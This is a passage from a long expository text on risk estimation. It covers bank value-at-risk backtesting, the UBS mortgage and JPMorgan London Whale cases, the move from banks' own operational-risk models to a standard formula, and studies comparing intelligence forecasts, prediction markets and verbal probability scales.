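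As early as 1996, banks had given the committee little evidence that their models captured the risk of a particular borrower defaulting. The committee therefore required banks to hold at least half the standard charge for risks specific to individual securities, regardless of their models' results.

### Ten bad days in 250

Because a bank may have an incentive to report a low VaR, the committee used backtesting to check the figure. Backtesting compares each day's one-day VaR with the gain or loss that follows. A day on which the loss exceeds VaR is an "exception". A correct 99 percent model should produce two or three exceptions in 250 trading days, about a year.

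Chance alone can produce more exceptions than expected, so the Basle Committee's *Supervisory Framework for the Use of "Backtesting"* (1996) sorts the results into three zones. Up to four exceptions put a model in the green zone, where the multiplier stays at three. Five to nine put it in the yellow zone, where the multiplier normally rises to between 3.4 and 3.85 unless the bank can show that its model is sound. Ten or more put it in the red zone, where the multiplier rises to four and the supervisor investigates.

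The committee calculated how often models of different quality would land in each zone if exceptions were independent of each other:

| Share of days the model really covers | Green, 0–4 exceptions | Yellow, 5–9 | Red, 10 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 percent (correct) | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 98 percent | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 97 percent | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 95 percent | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

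A model that covers only 97 percent of days puts the example bank's VaR at $18.8 million instead of $23.3 million, which cuts its required capital from $221 million to $178 million before any penalty. The bank then has about a one-in-eight chance of finishing a year in the green zone. In the red zone it would have to hold about $238 million. Averaged over all the zones, the bank would hold roughly $216 million with the faulty model and $225 million with a correct one, so the penalties cancel most of the capital saved by understating VaR in this way.

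No estimate of core damage has ever been put to a test this strict. But the test checks losses that should occur two or three times a year, while the capital is meant to cover much rarer ones, so a model can pass and still be wrong about disasters. The committee told supervisors to worry more about losses far above VaR than about those just over it, but the zones depend only on the number of exceptions.

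### Fifty billion dollars that barely counted

The Swiss bank UBS was among the banks that lost most when the American mortgage market collapsed in 2007. According to the Swiss Federal Banking Commission's *Subprime Crisis* (2008), UBS wrote off about $42.8 billion in 2007 and the first half of 2008. Half of that came from "super senior" securities. To make these, a bank pools mortgage-backed bonds and divides the income into layers. The super senior layer loses money only after losses have used up the layers below it. Rating agencies gave this layer their highest rating, AAA.

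UBS built such securities for clients and kept the super senior layers, which were hard to sell because they paid so little. By the start of the crisis it held $50 billion of them. Its staff considered these positions "VaR neutral", so the main internal risk reports left them out, and international rules required little capital against them. Most business lines had no limit on the face value they could hold.

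The reports also left out positions that UBS considered fully hedged. For some of these, the bank had bought protection against only the first 2 to 4 percent of losses. If such a position, worth $1 billion, fell by 30 percent, the protection would pay at most $40 million of the $300 million loss, yet senior managers would not have seen the position. They learned the true size of the bank's mortgage holdings in August 2007.

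A VaR model estimates future price movements from past ones, and UBS used five years of data. *UBS report lists failures in risk management*, a Risk.net news summary of what the bank told its shareholders, describes those years as ones of "relatively positive growth". AAA securities had hardly moved in price, so the model assigned them hardly any risk. In a falling market, however, losses can suddenly use up the lower layers that protect AAA securities. UBS's internal auditors raised this with a risk committee after a hedge fund business inside the bank lost money on mortgages. The committee ordered a closer look at the investment bank's positions, but the results arrived after the crisis had begun.

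On January 1, 2008, UBS took its illiquid mortgage positions out of both VaR and backtesting. *5,500 jobs to go at UBS as losses continue* (Risk.net) reports that the bank's ten-day VaR fell from 665 million Swiss francs to 306 million. UBS said VaR was "neither an adequate measure of the risks in such illiquid positions" nor a suitable way to control them. Even without those positions, the bank had 11 exceptions in the first quarter. In its next quarterly report, UBS (2008) counted another 11, all in the first half of the quarter.

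A correct model would have produced one or two exceptions in six months. UBS had 22, more than twice the number that puts a model in the red zone over a full year. The bank attributed the second group of exceptions largely to unprecedented movements in the extra interest that risky borrowers pay, and to asset classes that used to move together no longer doing so. UBS then refined how its model treated these risks, and the investment bank's ten-day VaR rose from 299 million francs at the end of March to 388 million at the end of June.

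Backtesting had therefore revealed the problem, but too late. UBS could not record an exception on a mortgage security until the price fell, and by then it could not sell $50 billion of these securities. Until then, years without large losses had made the model look sound, as years without an accident can make an estimate of reactor risk look sound.

The Swiss commission found no sign that managers had knowingly taken these risks for bonuses, or that risk controllers had deliberately ignored them. It blamed a chain of errors, including stress tests that were too mild. Staff had rejected harsher assumptions as unrealistic. Top executives relied mainly on the stress tests to manage risk, so the failure lay in the bank's judgment about mortgages as well as in VaR. Other banks, the rating agencies and the supervisors had made much the same mistake.

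### JPMorgan's new model

A limit more clearly affected the measurement at JPMorgan Chase, which was formed when Chase Manhattan bought J.P. Morgan in 2000. Its Chief Investment Office invested the bank's surplus deposits and also traded credit derivatives, contracts whose payouts depend on whether companies default on their debts. One trader's positions were so large that other traders called him the London Whale.

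In January 2012 the office exceeded its VaR limit on four days in a row. It switched to a new model on January 30, and VaR immediately appeared to fall by half, according to the case study *JPMorgan Chase London Whale C*. The office was within its limit again without having sold anything. Over the first quarter, the net face value of its credit derivatives portfolio grew from $51 billion to $157 billion.

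The bank's own inquiry later found that a formula in one of the new model's spreadsheets divided by the sum of two rates instead of their average. The sum is twice the average, so the error probably halved the measured volatility. In April the bank reported an average VaR of $67 million for the office in the first quarter. In May, after going back to the old model, it corrected the figure to $129 million. The portfolio went on to lose at least $6.2 billion.

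The spreadsheet error was an accident, but the decision to change the model at that time is harder to excuse. *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, found that the office "hurriedly adopted" the new model while over its limit. According to a passage reprinted by Common Dreams (2013), traders, risk staff and analysts often attacked the accuracy of risk measures and proposed changes that would lower the results. Managers were regularly told that risk limits had been breached, but they mostly ignored the breaches or raised the limits.

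In the office's defense, its analysts had concluded that the old model overstated risk, and banks do have to improve their models. UBS had also changed its model after bad results, but its change raised reported risk, while JPMorgan's brought a unit back under a limit it was exceeding. The office was also trying to reduce its risk-weighted assets, the total regulators use to calculate a bank's capital requirement. *JP Morgan manipulated VAR and CRM models at London whale unit*, a Risk.net report on the Senate findings, treats the capital measures as central to the affair.

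The old model would have kept the office in breach of its limit, which might have made someone senior ask why. Like the new one, it would not have predicted a loss of $6.2 billion, because the losses built up over months in positions too large to sell quickly. By April 2013 JPMorgan had used at least four VaR models for the portfolio in 15 months, according to a press report reproduced in Better Markets' *JPMorgan Switches Risk Model Again After Whale Loss* (2013).

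### Two portfolios with the same VaR

In 2012 the Basel Committee proposed replacing VaR in the capital calculation with expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst days. It adopted the change in 2016 and revised the rules in 2019. Under these rules, expected shortfall is the average loss in the worst 2.5 percent of outcomes.

Two hypothetical portfolios face the same 1,000 equally likely days. On the ten worst days, the first loses $25 million, and the second, which resembles a business that sells insurance against a crash, loses $200 million. On the next 15 worst days, each loses $20 million. On the other 975 days, both make a small profit.

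| | First portfolio | Second portfolio |
|---|---|---|
| 99 percent VaR | $20 million | $20 million |
| Exceptions expected in 250 days | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Expected shortfall, worst 2.5 percent | $22 million | $92 million |

Both portfolios lose more than $20 million on exactly 1 percent of days, so they have the same VaR and are equally likely to pass a backtest. The first has an expected shortfall of (15 × 20 + 10 × 25)/25, or $22 million, and the second has an expected shortfall of (15 × 20 + 10 × 200)/25, or $92 million. For a portfolio whose gains and losses follow the bell curve, the two measures are almost equal. The bank with a standard deviation of $10 million has an expected shortfall of about $23.4 million and a VaR of $23.3 million.

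Expected shortfall removes the advantage that value at risk gives to positions that rarely lose money but then lose a great deal, but only if the bank knows about those large losses. UBS had five years of calm prices for its super senior securities, so the average loss on its worst days would also have been small. To address this, the new rules require banks to base the calculation on a period of financial stress and to hold extra capital for risks with too few real prices to support a model, though neither change would have caught a wrong formula in a spreadsheet.

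The new measure is also harder to check, because it takes many rare losses to judge whether an average of them is right, whereas exceptions only have to be counted. The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* therefore keeps backtesting and applies it to individual trading desks as well as to the whole bank. A desk that fails can now lose permission to use its model even if results elsewhere in the bank are good.

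### Rules with moving dates

Putting these standards into law has taken much longer than writing them. The European Union planned to apply the new trading capital charges from January 2025 but postponed them by a year, and in June 2025 the European Commission postponed them again, to January 2027. British regulators also moved their start to January 2027, and in July 2025 they proposed delaying the part that covers internal models until January 2028. American regulators published a proposal in July 2023, which banks fiercely opposed. In September 2024 the Federal Reserve's head of supervision announced extensive changes to it, but the regulators had not adopted a final rule by the end of 2025.

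European officials justified the delays mainly by the need to keep their banks competitive with American ones. The banks' risk calculations determine how much capital they must hold, so each government has a reason to wait for others to act first. This concern would be unlikely to arise if banks used the calculations only to compare their own trading desks.

### What the binding limits did

VaR has taken root in banks. They still calculate it every day and check it against outcomes, long after Weatherstone retired. It has also changed decisions. JPMorgan's traders would have had no reason to fight over the measurement if nobody acted on it.

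When managers only consult VaR, they can treat it as a guide to ordinary losses and look elsewhere for the rare ones. Once they use it to set limits and capital, a trader can get more room by finding positions to which the model assigns little risk, or by getting a different model. The model assigned little risk to UBS's super senior securities, though nobody at the bank seems to have set out to exploit it. The securities paid so little that they were worth holding only in huge amounts, which the bank could do because they used up so little capital. JPMorgan's office got more room by changing its model.

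The evidence for distortion is stronger at JPMorgan, which changed its model within weeks of a breach. UBS would probably have lost a lot of money even if VaR had been purely advisory, because almost everyone believed the ratings. The capital rule made the mistake cheaper to repeat, but the Swiss commission did not estimate how much of the $50 billion the rule accounted for.

UBS had few checks on its mortgage business that were separate from its risk estimates, whereas a nuclear plant must keep its safety margins whatever its risk estimate. In March 2007 one of the bank's risk committees rejected a proposal for firm limits on the size of the balance sheet, partly because the bank trusted its other controls. The Swiss commission thought that a ceiling on the face value of the super senior positions would have made up for the weakness in VaR. Such a ceiling needs no probabilities, and a new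 model cannot raise it. The Basel Committee has since adopted a similar safeguard, a floor on the capital requirements that banks calculate with their own models.

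## Banks' own models of rare operational losses, 2004 to 2026

In 2004 the Basel Committee agreed to accept banks' models of rare operational losses as well as their trading models. A bank can test its trading model every day, but the operational losses were so rare that nobody could test a model of them within a lifetime. The committee's new standards, known as Basel II, required banks to hold capital for operational risk, which the committee defines as the risk of loss from "inadequate or failed internal processes, people and systems or from external events". This includes fraud by an employee, a mistyped order, a computer failure and a flood at head office. The definition also covers legal risk, including lawsuits, but not damage to a bank's reputation.

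Banks could calculate their capital for operational losses with a simple formula based on income or, if their supervisor agreed, use the Advanced Measurement Approach (AMA). Under the rules in the Basel Committee's *Advanced Measurement Approaches*, a bank's capital requirement equaled its own model's estimate of the loss it should exceed in only one year in 1,000. Banking regulators had thus based a binding requirement on the probability of a rare disaster, which the NRC still declines to do.

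### Twenty losses and a thousand years

Banks had four kinds of evidence: their own past losses, other banks' losses, scenarios, and indicators of how well they controlled their business. They could mix these in any proportions they liked, according to the Risk.net article *Weighing criticism of the SMA reveals a lack of balance*. The SMA, or Standardised Measurement Approach, is the formula proposed to replace the models.

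Suppose a bank has had 20 losses above $10 million in ten years. Its analysts take two a year as the average and fit a curve to the sizes. A computer then simulates a year by drawing a number of losses, drawing a size for each from the curve, and adding up the sizes. After a million simulated years, the analysts rank the totals, and the thousandth largest is the capital requirement.

The result depends on the far end of the curve, where the bank has no data. One common choice is the Pareto curve,

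P(loss > x) = (10/x)^α,

with x in millions of dollars. The smaller α is, the more common enormous losses are. The usual estimate of α is the number of losses divided by the sum of ln(x/10) over all of them. If that sum is 13.3, α is 20/13.3, or 1.5. In a year bad enough to matter, one loss usually makes up most of the total, so the analysts can approximate the simulation by looking for the single loss that the bank should exceed once in 1,000 years:

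2 × (10/x)^1.5 = 1/1,000.

This gives about $1.6 billion. The largest loss in a ten-year record from the same curve would typically be under $100 million, so the analysts are extrapolating to a loss more than 15 times as large as any they have seen.

They could also have chosen a lognormal curve, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. If it peaks at $10 million on that scale and the losses above $10 million have the same average logarithm as before, the single loss is only about $180 million. A full simulation would give somewhat more, but far less than the Pareto curve gives. Twenty losses are often too few to show which curve is right.

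Now the bank loses a lawsuit and pays $300 million. This adds one to the number of losses and 3.4 to the sum of logarithms, so α falls to 21/16.7, or about 1.25. Refitting both curves gives:

| Curve | Single loss exceeded once in 1,000 years, before the lawsuit | After the lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| Lognormal | $180 million | $330 million |
| Pareto | $1.6 billion | $4.4 billion |

Even if the first Pareto curve was exactly right, a ten-year record had about a one-in-nine chance of containing a loss as large as the lawsuit. Yet including the lawsuit nearly triples the Pareto result. The highest figure in the table is 24 times the lowest, and careful analysts could have produced either.

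Waiting ten years would reveal little about whether a bank has correctly estimated its once-in-1,000-years loss. A correct estimate has a 99 percent chance of not being exceeded in that time, but an estimate so low that the bank should exceed it once every 50 years still has an 82 percent chance. Banks pool their loss records through an industry association, and 100 banks over ten years provide 1,000 bank-years of experience. But the banks differ from one another, and their losses are not independent, since the 2008 crisis brought lawsuits against many of them at once.

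### Why the committee gave up on the models

In *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* (March 2016), the Basel Committee proposed to abolish the Advanced Measurement Approach. Its two main reasons were the approach's "inherent complexity" and the wide range of modeling practices, which made banks' results hard to compare. The committee said these had increased the variation in risk-weighted assets and "eroded confidence" in capital ratios.

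According to the Basel Committee's *Basel III* (2017), many people lost faith in banks' reported capital ratios at the height of the financial crisis, and reducing excessive variation was a key aim of the reforms that followed. In a 2013 study, the committee measured how far banks disagreed about the risk of loans by having 32 large banking groups rate the same real governments, banks and companies as borrowers. It estimated that differences in practice could move a 10 percent capital ratio down to 8 percent or up to 12 percent in the most extreme cases. Operational risk is harder to test this way because no two banks have the same staff, computers and lawsuits.

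PwC's *Operational risk* (2018) notes that capital requirements turned out too low to cover some firms' losses in the crisis. Banks may have tuned their models to reduce the capital they had to hold, or they may have extrapolated honestly from years with few large losses.

Banks had a motive to tune their models. The Risk Accounting Standards Board's *Comment on Operational Risk Measurement, Supervisory Evidence, and Forward-Looking Risk Sensitivity* (2026), a letter to American regulators from a private British group, points out that when a model determines required capital, a bank will judge the model partly by how much capital it saves. But the evidence that banks acted on this motive is much weaker for operational risk than for trading, where investigators documented how JPMorgan's traders tried to lower their risk measures. In the United States, operational risk models produced high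 figures. Regulators there expect their replacement charge to be "substantially lower" than the models' results, in a passage quoted in the Bank Policy Institute's *Regulatory Capital Rule* (2026), a letter from five trade groups.

American banks, however, had less to gain from tuning their models. The largest had to calculate their capital both with their models and with a standard method that had no separate charge for operational risk, and they had to satisfy both. The requirement was usually higher under the standard method, so the once-in-1,000-years figure seldom determined how much capital they held.

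Supervisors did not accept every model. The Risk.net comment piece *Basel op risk modelling blow shifts focus to Pillar 2* mentions at least two sizable banks that struggled to get theirs approved. But if a bank chose a lognormal curve, its supervisor could rarely have proved that it should have used a Pareto curve, whatever the bank's motive. Even without catching a bank cheating, regulators could conclude that such a model was a poor basis for a legal minimum.

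### A formula without a probability

The replacement, which the committee agreed in December 2017, starts from the business indicator, a measure of a bank's size drawn from its financial statements. The bank multiplies the first billion euros of the indicator by 12 percent, the part between 1 and 30 billion by 15 percent, and anything above that by 18 percent. The rates rise because regulators expect operational risk to grow faster than the business. The bank then adjusts the result for its own history:

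capital = business indicator component × loss multiplier,

loss multiplier = ln(e − 1 + (loss component / business indicator component)^0.8).

The Basel Committee defines the loss component as 15 times the bank's average annual operational losses over the previous ten years. The multiplier is one when the two components are equal.

A bank with a business indicator of $5 billion, using dollars for simplicity, has a business indicator component of 0.12 × $1 billion + 0.15 × $4 billion, or $720 million. If it loses $48 million in an average year, its loss component is also $720 million, and so is its capital charge. A $300 million lawsuit raises the ten-year average loss to $78 million and the loss component to $1.17 billion. The multiplier rises from 1 to 1.16 and the charge to about $836 million, a 16 percent increase, whereas the same lawsuit nearly tripled the Pareto result.

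Two banks with the same accounts and losses now get the same capital charge, and anyone with the figures can check it. But the committee dropped the probability standard along with the models, so the formula has no target for how often losses should exceed the capital.

### The 72.5 percent floor

The committee kept models for loans and trading but limited how far they could reduce required capital. The Basel Committee's *Governors and Heads of Supervision finalise Basel III reforms* announced that risk-weighted assets calculated with internal models cannot fall below 72.5 percent of the standard figure. KPMG's *Basel Committee revised standards* (2017) explains that a bank calculates both the modelled total and this minimum, then uses the higher one.

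If the standard methods give $100 billion and the bank's models give $80 billion, the bank uses $80 billion. If it refines the models and they give $60 billion, it must use the floor of $72.5 billion. Reducing the estimate below the floor doesn't lower the figure the bank must use, whether the reduction comes from better risk management or a more convenient assumption. The floor applies to the total, so a bank can still offset very low results in one business with cautious ones in another.

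The committee's choices broadly follow how well each kind of model can be checked against experience. Trading models are tested daily, and the committee kept them with new safeguards. Loan defaults are rarer, but a large bank sees many each year, and the committee kept those models subject to a floor. It dropped the models of operational disasters, which neither the bank nor its supervisor could expect to test usefully.

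### The American and European rules in 2026

American regulators proposed to go further in March 2026. In *Basel III proposal, GSIB surcharge proposal, and standardized approach proposal*, a memo to the Federal Reserve's board, Aiken, Barger and colleagues (2026) recommended eliminating the advanced approaches, the rules under which the largest American banks use internal models for loans and operational risk. They wrote that these rules had added "complexity and burden without commensurate benefits". Banks could still use models for trading risk where the data and models were good enough. The Federal Reserve's *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026) describes an operational risk charge in line with business volume, with reductions for activities such as investment management that have produced fewer losses.

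Schroeder (2026) reported in *Bowman* on December 1 that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, expected a final vote on the proposal by the end of the year.

The European Union replaced banks' own operational risk models with the standard formula on January 1, 2025. Its 2024 banking regulation leaves past losses out of the capital charge, in effect fixing the loss multiplier at one. European banks may still model their loans, subject to a floor that rises from 50 percent in 2025 to 72.5 percent in 2030. In Britain, the advanced measurement approach is due to end on January 1, 2027, according to Katalysys' *UK Basel 3.1*.

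The Basel committee let each country choose whether to count banks' past losses. ORX's *Basel III SMA implementation tracker*, from the association that pools banks' loss data, shows that Canada counts them and Australia does not. In the Risk.net article *Revised SMA could allow banks to ignore past op risk losses*, Dimitris Bartzilas of Credit Suisse objected that this discretion undercut the comparability that was supposed to justify the change. His objection was reasonable, although banks within one country are now easier to compare.

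Banks are still arguing about the result. The Bank Policy Institute and its allies want American regulators to apply the 12 percent rate to banks of every size, which would cut the largest banks' operational risk-weighted assets by $272 billion. They compare the proposed charge, 15.9 percent of revenue, with operational losses in 2008, the worst year on record, which came to 15.5 percent of revenue at eight of the largest American banks. The Federal Reserve's stress tests would add another 5 percentage points to the charge.

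They add that the 2008 figure overstates that year's losses because it includes legal costs that banks paid over several years. Even so, their test is far weaker than the old standard. The data go back only to the early 2000s, and capital that covers the worst year in about 25 need not cover the worst in 1,000. The figures also combine eight banks, and a single bank can do much worse than the group. But outsiders can follow a dispute about a published percentage more easily than one about the tail of a bank's private model.

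### What business volume leaves out

Practitioners attacked the 2016 proposal as soon as it appeared, and some called it "insanity" and "a disaster". They complained that it would penalize a bank for old losses in businesses it had since sold, while failing to capture current risks. Peter Sands, a former chief executive of Standard Chartered, argued that it gave banks few if any reasons to manage operational risk better, according to the Risk.net article *Don’t let the SMA kill op risk modelling*.

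The Risk Accounting Standards Board, which supports removing the models, gives an example of what a formula can miss. Two payment businesses have similar income and volumes. One relies on aging computers and manual checks and is behind on repairs, while the other has automated controls and fixes problems promptly. A charge based on business volume would be about the same for both, although most people would expect the first to lose more.

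Leaving out past losses makes this worse. The board cites research by Federal Reserve staff, who found that a bank's past operational losses help predict its future ones, even after allowing for many financial characteristics. They suggested that past losses reflect hard-to-observe factors, such as the quality of a bank's controls. They also found that the number of past losses generally predicts future losses better than their size does. The committee's multiplier uses average losses in money, which one lawsuit can dominate, so even the countries that include past losses are not using the more informative measure.

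The critics are right that the new formula gives little credit for better control. The AMA offered that credit, but it is harder to show that it rewarded good control in practice, because a bank could lower its modeled figure much more, and more cheaply, by choosing a different loss curve than by replacing old computers.

Some of the work continues without the capital incentive. Moore & Van Allen's *Capital recalibration* notes that the American proposal would still require an independent operational risk function and the collection of loss data. The Federal Reserve also uses its own statistical model of operational losses in its stress tests. Elsewhere, banks may still use models when supervisors review their individual capital needs under Pillar 2. But a duty to record losses does not oblige a bank to estimate the loss it should expect to exceed only once in 1,000 years, and banks will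 no longer need a regulator's permission to stop making that estimate.

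## Forecasting tournaments and prediction markets, 2005 to 2026

In a 2002 National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons, American intelligence agencies used "we assess" to introduce the claim that Baghdad was making chemical weapons again, and "we judge" to introduce the claim that its biological weapons program was active. Both claims were wrong. Friedman, Baker and colleagues point out in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* that such verbs mark a claim as uncertain but probably true, and give almost no indication of how probable. In 2005 the presidential commission that investigated the failure asked the agencies for routine ways of quantifying uncertainty, almost thirty years after the Defense Intelligence Agency had tried using percentages.

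### Seven phrases

The Director of National Intelligence, who coordinates the agencies, sets common standards for analysis in Intelligence Community Directive 203. The 2015 version ties seven levels of likelihood to percentage ranges:

| Phrase | Range |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance, or remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
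| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

This is Kent's scheme, made official half a century after he proposed it. But the agencies have not always followed it. The National Intelligence Council had said in a 2007 estimate on Iran that precise figures "would imply more rigor than we intend". In January 2017 the agencies attached a seven-step scale to their assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 election, but used none of its phrases in their key judgments. Instead, the CIA and the FBI stated "high confidence" that President Putin had tried to help Donald Trump win, and the National Security Agency stated "moderate confidence".

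These labels, like the DIA's letter grades in 1976, are supposed to describe the basis for a judgment, not its probability. A reader of the 2017 assessment could not tell whether the National Security Agency thought the claim was less likely than the other agencies did, or only less well supported.

### Trading in points

In 2010 the intelligence agencies opened a prediction market on their classified network. In such a market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed amount if an event happens. For example, a contract might pay $1 if North Korea tests a nuclear weapon by a certain date. If it trades at 60 cents, the traders collectively put the chance at about 60 percent. A trader who believes the chance is 80 percent can expect to gain 20 cents per contract by buying, and such purchases push the price up.

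The agencies used points instead of dollars to avoid conflicts of interest. The Pentagon's research agency had abandoned a similar market in 2003, when critics likened it to gambling on terrorism, according to *Getting it Righter, Faster* (2017), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS. On the intelligence market, 4,300 people made about 190,000 forecasts, according to *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022). The traders learned how each question turned out.

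### The tournaments

From 2011 to 2015, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds risky research for US intelligence agencies, ran forecasting tournaments. Teams of researchers competed to produce the most accurate probabilities for questions IARPA set, such as whether China's economy would grow faster than a given rate in a given quarter. IARPA worded each question so that a judge could later say clearly whether the event had happened.

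The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won the tournament. It relied mainly on prediction polls, in which volunteers enter a probability and can revise it until the question closes. The project randomly assigned volunteers to work alone or in teams, and gave a random subset an hour of online training in habits such as basing a first estimate on how often similar events have happened. At the end of each year it named the top 2 percent "superforecasters".

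Friedman and colleagues analyzed 888,328 of these forecasts, made by 1,832 people on 380 yes-or-no questions. Untrained people working alone had an average Brier score of 0.189, against 0.25 for someone who always answers 50 percent. Trained people in teams scored 0.136, about 28 percent better. Because people were randomly assigned to training and teams, these probably account for most of the difference. Superforecasters scored 0.093. Some of that gap comes from selecting them for past accuracy, but they generally stayed ahead in later years, when forecasters who had merely been lucky would have slipped back toward the average.

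The project then combined the individual forecasts, giving more weight to people with good records, and pushed the result away from 50 percent, a step called extremizing. Suppose two forecasters start from even odds, and each learns a different fact that is twice as probable if the event is coming as if it isn't. Each will forecast 67 percent, so their average will also be 67 percent. But someone who knew both facts would double the odds twice, to 4 to 1, and forecast 80 percent. If both forecasters learned the same fact, 67 percent is right and extremizing makes the forecast worse, so a team has to use past questions to work out how far to extremize.

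Samotin and colleagues report that the combined forecasts were more accurate than the intelligence market's, and CNAS reports that they were also more accurate than those of intelligence analysts.

### Ninety-nine questions from 41 reports

Comparing a prediction market with ordinary analysis is difficult because analysts seldom give numbers. In *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, Stastny and Lehner (2018) turned statements in 41 well-regarded intelligence reports from 2012 to 2014 into 99 questions and posted them on the market. They also asked five experienced analysts to read the reports. For each question, a reader first gave a personal forecast, then the probability that the report implied, then that probability adjusted for recent events, and finally a revised personal forecast. Most questions had only two or three readers because few people had clearance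 for all the reports.

On average, the market had given a 70 percent probability to what actually happened, compared with 58 percent for the reports as the readers understood them. The market's access to later news seems to explain little of this lead. At least 13 days passed between a report's publication and the posting of its questions, but the lead shrank as the delay grew, from 17 percentage points when the delay was at most 35 days to 2 points when it was more than 50. Adjusting the reports for recent events also closed only a small part of the gap.

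Neither the market nor the reports were well calibrated. Of the 15 events that the market put at around 70 percent, four happened, and of the 24 that the reports put at that level, eight did. Readers often disagreed about what a report meant. On 22 of the 83 questions with more than one reader, their interpretations differed by 50 percentage points or more. Kent had found the same problem with the phrase "serious possibility" in 1951.

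David Mandel, a psychologist at Canada's defense research agency, reanalyzed the data. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, doubted that a person who has just written down a forecast can put it aside and report only what a document implies. He also calculated Brier scores for the readers' own forecasts, which Stastny and Lehner had not compared with the market:

| Forecast | Average Brier score |
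|---|---|
| Readers' own, after reading the report | 0.150 |
| Market | 0.188 |
| Readers' own, before reading the report | 0.194 |
| Report as read, adjusted for recent events | 0.238 |
| Report as read | 0.252 |

Five analysts working alone did as well as the market before they read the reports, and perhaps a little better afterward, though that lead could be chance. Traders also chose their questions and when to answer them, and only people who liked forecasting took part. Mandel concluded that the study had not shown that crowds beat analysts. He wanted the agencies to give the same questions to a market and to analysts working in the usual way, some using the Directive's seven phrases and others using numbers.

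His objection defeats the claim about crowds but is weaker against the claim about reports. Mandel found that readers' own forecasts correlated strongly (0.52) with their interpretations of the report, and took this as a sign that the forecasts had contaminated the interpretations, but well-informed readers and authors should often agree anyway. Readers were less accurate when they had to work out what a report implied. Either the authors had forecast badly or the wording had hidden what they thought, and a policy maker reading the same report would have had the same problem.

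The reports were still useful. In 37 cases, readers moved their forecasts away from the report's after reading it, and in 32 of those the new forecast was more accurate. Stastny and Lehner inferred that these readers had learned from the reasoning while rejecting the conclusion.

### Six in ten or seven in ten

A critic can accept all these scores and still think analysts should keep percentages out of their reports. Wars and coups have no long run of similar cases to count, and a small accident can change their course. John Maynard Keynes wrote of such matters, "We simply do not know." Mark Lowenthal, an intelligence veteran, asks in a leading textbook what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance, apart from the analyst's greater conviction. If nothing does, the number suggests more knowledge than the analyst has, and readers may act on it. The DIA's readers in 1976 did trust reports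 more when they contained percentages. Experts also tend to be overconfident, so vague words might improve their judgments by making extreme ones more moderate.

Vague wording can also mislead decision-makers. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961, the Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of overthrowing Fidel Castro at about 30 percent. They told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance of success", and he took this as encouragement. Any agreed scale would have prevented that misunderstanding, even if the chiefs had given no number. Under Directive 203, they would have had to write "unlikely". The case for percentages therefore depends on whether distinctions finer than those between such terms contain real information.

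Friedman and colleagues tested this by rounding each tournament forecast to the midpoint of its verbal category and scoring it again. Suppose a forecaster says 60 percent on half of the questions and 75 percent on the other half. Both count as "likely", a category with a midpoint of 67.5 percent. If the distinction is real, and the events happen 60 and 75 percent of the time, rounding worsens the expected Brier score from 0.214 to 0.219. If the distinction is only gut feeling, and both kinds of event happen 67.5 percent of the time, rounding improves the score from 0.225 to 0.219. So if Lowenthal is right, rounding should do no harm.

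It did harm in nearly every comparison. The table gives the increase in error on the median question:

| Forecasters | Directive 203's seven ranges | Seven equal ranges | Three confidence levels | Two categories ("we judge" or not) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, working alone | 0.6% | 0.2% | 3.6% | 9.9% |
| Trained, in teams | 0.9% | 2.4% | 11.0% | 30.1% |
| Superforecasters | 1.7% | 10.2% | 54.7% | 141.7% |

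The 0.2 percent figure is too small to distinguish from chance, but all the others are real losses. Even untrained volunteers could make finer distinctions than "high", "moderate" and "low". Rounding destroyed more information when the forecasters were better, so vague categories would lose the most information from the best analysts' forecasts.

The same figures are also a good defense of Directive 203. Rounding forecasts to its seven ranges reduced trained teams' accuracy by less than 1 percent on a typical question, because the ranges are narrow near 0 and 100 percent, where small differences matter most. An agency that actually used the ranges would keep most of the benefit of numerical forecasts. The serious losses of accuracy come from confidence levels and verbs with no probability attached, which the agencies relied on in 2002 and again in 2017.

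The results are weak evidence about events years away, because the average forecast came 76 days before its question closed. The forecasters were volunteers, and all of them gave numbers, so the study could not compare them with people who had thought in words from the start. The 380 questions were also too few to show whether anyone can tell a one-in-1,000 chance from one in 100,000. The study did not test what readers would do with the numbers.

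### No office to run it

By 2018 the agencies had a working market, a winning method and published evidence of accuracy. The National Intelligence Council took over the market for a time, then handed it back to IARPA, whose leaders decided that running a permanent service was outside their job of developing new methods. Funding ended in 2020. One insider estimated that analysts cited the market in only 10 to 20 finished reports while it ran. The Good Judgment Project's training material circulated among analysts, but nobody Samotin and colleagues interviewed knew of any attempt to put forecasts from prediction polls into finished reports.

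They interviewed 25 national security professionals in 2021 and 2022 and sorted the obstacles they described:

- Sixty percent described bureaucratic obstacles. No office was responsible for the forecasts, and analysts gained nothing by using them. Some thought that managers feared a record of their own mistakes, or that experts disliked a system that ignored rank.
- Fifty-six percent said decision makers were not interested. One argued that most important choices do not depend on whether a chance is 20 or 40 percent.
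- Forty-eight percent said people did not know how accurate the forecasts were. One former skeptic had assumed the traders were bored colleagues "who did not have an actual job".
- Only 8 percent said the tools were hard to use, and the same share said people distrusted methods they could not follow.

Many interviewees thought a senior official who asked for the forecasts could have solved the first two problems. Sixty percent favored requiring analysts to mention a crowd forecast and explain any disagreement with it, while opponents expected analysts to treat this as a formality. Most interviewees had been involved with forecasting, so they may have been too ready to blame everyone else. Still, they had little reason to play down technical faults that a better design could fix.

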